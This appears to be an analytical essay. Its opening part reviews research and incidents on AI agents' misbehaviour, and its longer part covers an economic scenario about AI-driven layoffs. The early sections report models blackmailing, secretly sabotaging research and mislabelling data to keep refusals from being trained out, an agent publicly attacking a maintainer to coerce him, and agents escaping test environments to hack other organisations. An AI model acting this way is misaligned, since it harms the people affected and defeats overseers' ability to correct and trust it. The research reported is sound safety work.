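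The researchers' better method used training examples that hardly resembled the test. In each one, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The AI has no emails to read and is not threatened with shutdown. This training improved the test scores by about the same amount with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the separate audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

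In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the earlier safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. They suggest that when a model had to act on its own with email or other tools, it fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. One clue came from a variant about sabotaging cancer research, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name was an incidental detail that should not have mattered, but the safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to a character called Claude.

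This explanation supports much of what the critics had said, since it means that the model was playing a part in a drama. The critics gave the results little weight for that reason, whereas Anthropic saw a fault to repair, because a model might also treat a real office as the opening of a story. The explanation does weaken the study as evidence for instrumental convergence, since a model that imitates a fictional AI has not necessarily worked out that staying on would serve its goals. It is also uncertain. The model may have been imitating stories about human blackmailers, or may have used the affair just because the emails made it so prominent, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

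The training results also suggest a replacement test for repairs, which is to check whether a repaired model still behaves well in a different situation. Training on imitation blackmail cases did badly on this test, and training on ethical advice did better. A company that declares its model safe because its blackmail rate is zero is reasoning like a critic who refutes one story and declares the danger over. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of zero on these tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

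### New scenarios and real incidents

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in newer models, using simulations without the affair or the blackmail. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a research project and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. It also said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Ten of the 11 other models never sabotaged the project secretly, though many interfered openly. The researchers warn that the rates don't provide a fair ranking, because they had searched for failures and tuned the scenarios to particular models.

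One experiment by Lynch and colleagues addresses the complaint that the scenarios closed off alternatives. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, when it had refused on ethical grounds. When told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed this consequence and left the rest unchanged, it did so only 3.3 percent of the time. They then restored the original consequence but let the model decline to answer. It usually declined, but it still gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent of cases. Closing off alternatives therefore increased the rate of wrong labels but did not fully explain it. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models were especially likely to sympathise with, so these rates don't apply to labelling in general.

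They also cite a real case of coercion. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force him or her to reconsider. No researcher had invented an affair or closed off the agent's other options. This is only one incident, but it is the kind of real situation that nostalgebraist had found missing.

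ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had left test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), the OpenAI case arose during cybersecurity testing, not in a staged dilemma about blackmail or replacement.

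These disclosures refute the conclusion, drawn from the contrived emails, that AI agents do serious unauthorised things only in fiction. They don't show that the agents were trying to survive, that they would blackmail anybody, or that the 96 percent figure predicts behaviour in a real office. Summerfield and colleagues' objection to using the 2025 experiment to measure propensity is as strong as before.

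## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis, an economic scenario

An AI can also cause harm by doing exactly what its buyers want. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, AI does office work well and cheaply, companies lay off the people who used to do it, and the American economy collapses for lack of customers. Citrini Research, which writes market research for investors, published the essay on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, an investment manager who supplied the idea.

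The essay is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028. Unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 stock index is 38 percent below its peak of October 2026. Layoffs began in software and spread to every business with office workers. Consumers use AI agents to find the cheapest deal on everything, which ruins companies that relied on customers not shopping around. Loans to software companies have failed, life insurers that held those loans are in trouble, and homeowners with excellent credit are starting to miss mortgage payments. By the conjunction rule, the whole sequence is very unlikely. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and the authors are certain that parts of it won't happen.

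The core mechanism is a loop with, in their words, "no natural brake":

1. AI gets better and cheaper.
2. Companies replace office workers with it and spend part of the savings on more AI.
3. The displaced workers spend less, and frightened colleagues who still have jobs save more.
4. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue.
5. To protect their profits, they cut more staff and buy more AI, which pays for further improvement.

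In one of the essay's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers have lost $30 million, its AI suppliers have gained $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The layoffs therefore reduce total demand only if the people who gained the $30 million spend and invest less of it than the workers would have spent, and if nobody else, such as the government, makes up the difference. The loop depends on this condition, because otherwise spending just moves from some businesses to others.

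### What moved the market

Share prices fell the next day, a Monday. Towfighi's *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.66 percent, the S&P 500 1.04 percent and the Nasdaq 1.13 percent. Among the companies the essay had named, American Express lost 7.2 percent, DoorDash 6.6 percent and the private equity firm KKR 8.9 percent.

Investors had other news to react to, though. President Trump had said over the weekend that he would raise his new tariffs from 10 to 15 percent, and investors were worried about Iran. IBM fell 13.2 percent, its biggest daily drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). The drop followed a blog post in which Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments run on IBM machines. The Dow weights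 companies by share price, so IBM's fall of $33.78 a share took more off the index than American Express's fall of $24.94. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press report, attributed the market's fall to tariffs and AI competition and didn't mention the essay.

Investors had also been selling shares over AI for weeks. The S&P 500 dropped 1.6 percent on 12 February (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*), more than it fell after the essay. On the Monday after the essay, the index opened roughly flat and briefly rose (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*), although anyone who had read the essay on Sunday had already had time to act on it.

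The individual share prices don't show whether the essay caused the falls either. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, Ares Management, which the essay doesn't name, fell 7 percent, while Blue Owl, which it does name, fell only 3.4 percent. Such firms were already under pressure from reports the week before that Blue Owl was restricting withdrawals. The evidence for the essay's influence is clearest for DoorDash, since none of these reports gives another reason for its fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

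The fall is no evidence for the loop in any case. A delivery app can lose its profits in a healthy economy.

### Objections to the figures and the speed

Frank Flight, who writes about the economy for the trading firm Citadel Securities, published the best-known rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the essay. He opened by citing an 11 percent rise in job advertisements for software engineers over a year and a survey that found no jump in the share of people who used AI daily at work. These figures show that mass replacement hadn't begun in February 2026. But the essay also says, when it returns to the present in its last lines, that "the negative feedback loops have not begun."

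Flight next argued that new technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, because reorganising a company is expensive and the last users gain least. An AI that can improve itself doesn't make its customers change any faster. The economist Anil Kashyap made a similar objection in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, asking readers who work in a large organisation whether it could pivot as quickly as the essay assumes. The Center had asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. The question was about share prices, not the loop, so the result isn't a verdict on the essay, though journalists could easily mistake it for one.

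The date of the crash is incidental to the loop, which would work the same way in 2035 as in 2028, although the date matters to an investor deciding when to sell, as it did to governments planning around AI 2027. The pace of the layoffs matters more. If companies took thirty years to replace the same number of people, many would retire and others would find new work, so their spending would never fall all at once. The loop works only if workers lose jobs faster than the economy can create new ones for them, and Kashyap's objection is a good reason to doubt that they will.

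Flight also argued that computing power limits how far AI can replace office workers. Replacing them would take far more of it than companies use today, and if demand pushed its price above the cost of human labour, replacement would stop. In the essay, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. The agent's price would have to rise to 75 times that amount to match the manager's salary, so Flight's limit matters only if the $200 figure is far too low, which it may be. Flight returned to the argument in April in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), where he wrote that investors were beginning to realise how much computing power AI adoption requires.

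One critic who wants the argument to fail still applies the replacement test to it, conceding most of these details in advance. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* considers the timing absurdly fast and the computing power insufficient, but tells readers they can "mentally push back all the dates" and then asks whether the crash would follow.

### Objections to the loop

Paul Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* also separates the essay's story from its mechanism. Krugman thought the essay exaggerated how disruptive AI would be but said he could be persuaded otherwise. He was "quite sure" that it was wrong about the wider economy. He argued that if AI makes some industries much more productive, their prices fall and people spend the savings on other things. He pointed out that streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing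 a recession. This objection is to the mechanism, so a defender can't answer it by replacing DoorDash with travel agents or 2028 with 2040.

Krugman misdescribed the essay in one respect when he wrote that it concentrated on middlemen and didn't stress the replacement of workers. Layoffs are the second step of the loop, and the essay discusses them throughout. His main objection doesn't depend on this mistake, because it applies to lost wages as much as to lost profits.

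Others made the same argument by tracing where the money goes. In the essay, DoorDash's profits vanish when dozens of rivals copy its app. Barro replied in *Good Things Are Good* that diners would then pay less, drivers would earn more or restaurants would keep more, and whoever gained could spend the difference. DoorDash is an incidental detail, but this answer applies to any company that loses its profits to competition. Albrecht applied it to the whole economy in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. In the essay, workers' share of national income falls from 56 to 46 percent. Albrecht replied that those ten percentage points go to owners of capital, who spend some and save the rest, and that their savings pay for investment such as data centres.

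In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen flatly answered no. He argued that very rapid progress would produce incredible new things to buy, so people would spend. This works for people who have money, but a former product manager who now drives a taxi for a quarter of the salary may want the new things just as much and be unable to pay for them.

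Flight added an argument from accounting. A country's output, Y, is the sum of what people buy:

Y = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, and X − M is exports minus imports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Citrini Research's phrase "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, is therefore nonsense if taken literally. The loop doesn't need the phrase. In the story, output grows through 2026 while companies invest, and shrinks in 2027 as consumers cut back, which breaks no accounting rule. The memo's later claim that in 2028 "the output is still there" is harder to defend.

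Flight concluded that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of human labour, no government response, hardly any new investment, and unlimited computing power. Near-total replacement is too strong a requirement. American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 without most jobs being automated. A slump requires spending to fall somewhat short of what the economy can produce, and a moderate number of layoffs can cause that shortfall if nothing offsets them.

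The essay's reply to the historical examples is that earlier inventions destroyed jobs and created others that people had to do, whereas AI is improving at the work displaced people would move into. Flight recalled John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that productivity would shrink the working week to fifteen hours, which was wrong because people wanted more goods instead of more leisure. But if AI can also make the additional goods, demand for them will create fewer jobs than it did before. This is a claim about future AI, and nobody can check it against the history of steam or electricity.

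### When income moves to people who spend little of it

The best defence of the loop is that, although every dollar a worker loses goes to somebody else, some people are much less likely to spend it than others. Finviz quotes the economic researcher Gerard MacDonell as saying that income from production must go to someone, "who is likely to spend it", but Flight himself concedes that owners of capital spend a smaller part of their income than workers do.

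The fall in consumption depends heavily on how much owners spend. In the essay, ten percent of national income moves from workers to owners. If workers would have spent 90 percent of that income and owners spend 40 percent, consumption falls by 10 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 5 percent of national income. That is about $1.6 trillion a year on Flight's figures for the size of the American economy. If owners spend 70 percent, consumption falls by 2 percent of national income, or about $650 billion.

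Albrecht expects investment in data centres to fill the gap. But only an increase in investment can replace lost consumption, because existing investment was already part of demand. In the essay, the largest cloud companies spend $600 to $800 billion a year on data centres. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, puts the major AI companies' investment commitments in 2025 at roughly $300 billion. The increase is therefore at most about $500 billion, which covers most of the smaller gap but less than a third of the larger one. Albrecht is right that the money doesn't vanish, but the essay's numbers are consistent with a slump if owners save enough of it.

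Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach this result in a full economic model. Automation shifts income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to capitalists, who like to accumulate wealth. Consumption drops, companies expect weak sales and invest less, and output falls even though productivity has risen. This answers the claim that savings automatically become investment.

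In Fornaro and Wolf's model, however, the slump happens only if policy doesn't react. A central bank can turn it into a boom by cutting interest rates far enough, but this has two difficulties. At first, keeping everyone employed requires real wages to fall, and since employers rarely cut pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. They suggest also subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. They think policy may decide whether AI causes a slump, and don't predict that it will.

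The memo dismisses interest-rate cuts because they can't make human intelligence scarce again. That is true, but they only have to keep total spending high enough for people to find other work. The essay's remaining claim, that governments will argue too long before acting, is a prediction about politics. Shah seems to think they could act in time. Two days after the essay's publication, Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that he was calling for a tax on gains from AI to cushion job losses.

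Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite the essay and ask why companies would keep cutting jobs if they could all foresee the result. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and each can replace a worker who earns 100 with AI that costs 30, saving 70. A laid-off worker recovers only a tenth of the lost wage elsewhere, and workers spend 90 percent of their pay on the industry's products, so each job cut also reduces the industry's sales by 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. The company that makes the cut loses only a tenth of those sales, 8.1, and its rivals lose the rest, so it goes ahead. When all ten do the same, each loses 81 for every 70 it saves. Even if the owners spent the whole 70 on the industry's products, they would not make up for the 81 in lost sales.

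Those figures are deliberately severe. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's milder illustration, workers spend half their pay in the industry and recover 30 percent of lost wages, so sales fall by 35 for every 100 in wages cut. Automation then raises profits overall, though companies automate about twice as much as they would jointly choose. The harm disappears if owners spend half of what they save by automating. The model also covers a single industry, so it counts money spent elsewhere as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think spending cuts would spread between industries and make matters worse, but new spending would spread too.

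Krugman allowed one exception to his argument. AI could cause a recession if the people who lost from it were deep in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this. The essay's best answer to him is its discussion of mortgages, which a reader could wrongly dismiss as colourful detail. Someone who earns $10,000 a month and pays $3,000 on a mortgage has $7,000 left. If wages and prices both fall by 20 percent, the mortgage payment stays the same, and the remaining $5,000 buys 11 percent less than the $7,000 did. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* argues that lower prices could leave people better off on lower wages, but this doesn't hold for everyone with a large fixed debt.

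Some defenders retreat to a weaker claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the analyst Paul Kedrosky's suggestion that AI might bring another "Engels' pause", a period like the early industrial revolution in Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower long-run consumption, depending partly on who owns the gains, and places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. Stagnant wages or lower long-run consumption would be a serious harm. But output grew throughout the original Engels' pause, so it is a precedent for inequality rather than for a crash.

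### The labour market by late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's report on the month's job figures, down from 4.28 percent when Flight wrote. The claim that layoffs are causing more layoffs across the whole economy was therefore not yet true. The figure is weaker evidence against the essay's timetable, in which the headline rate still looks fine at the end of 2026 and the recession begins in 2027. To reach 10.2 percent by June 2028, unemployment would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month. The rate also counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and the same report described stalled hiring and a loss of 6,000 jobs.

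The second step of the loop, in which companies use AI instead of office workers, has more support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be weak evidence for the third step. The essay relies on cuts among high earners, because the top tenth make more than half of all consumer purchases, while people in their first job buy much less.

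Data on pay and layoffs also bear on those early steps. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare, reports that employers attributed 27,645 American job cuts to AI in the first three months of 2026, more than to any other cause. After the essay appeared, Shah sketched a scenario in which companies cut 5 percent of white-collar jobs within 18 months. If about 80 million Americans hold such jobs, that would be four million cuts, whereas six quarters at the early 2026 rate would produce about 166,000. *GAGI* also cites a finding that weekly wages had risen 16.7 percent since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5 percent overall. This is evidence against the fall in office incomes that the essay describes, although average wages can also rise because companies have stopped hiring lower-paid beginners.

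Investment so far supports Albrecht and Flight. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, written for Citadel Securities in June, Nohshad Shah (2026) put AI investment commitments for the year at over $700 billion and cited an estimate of American growth above 3 percent. Prices so far fit neither side's expectations well. The essay ends in deflation, and its critics expect AI to make goods cheaper, but Liberty Street Economics found that demand from AI companies had been pushing prices up, including those of consumer electronics. Goods may get cheaper later, but lower prices can't yet explain why demand is holding up.

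Economists disagree about whether other people's spending would replace that of high earners who lose their jobs. None of these figures tests this, because too few high earners have lost their jobs so far. In the essay's scenario, the recession starts in the first half of 2027 and new weekly unemployment claims reach 487,000 that summer. If neither happens in 2027, the dates were wrong, but the loop itself would be refuted only if companies dismissed large numbers of office workers and total spending still held up.
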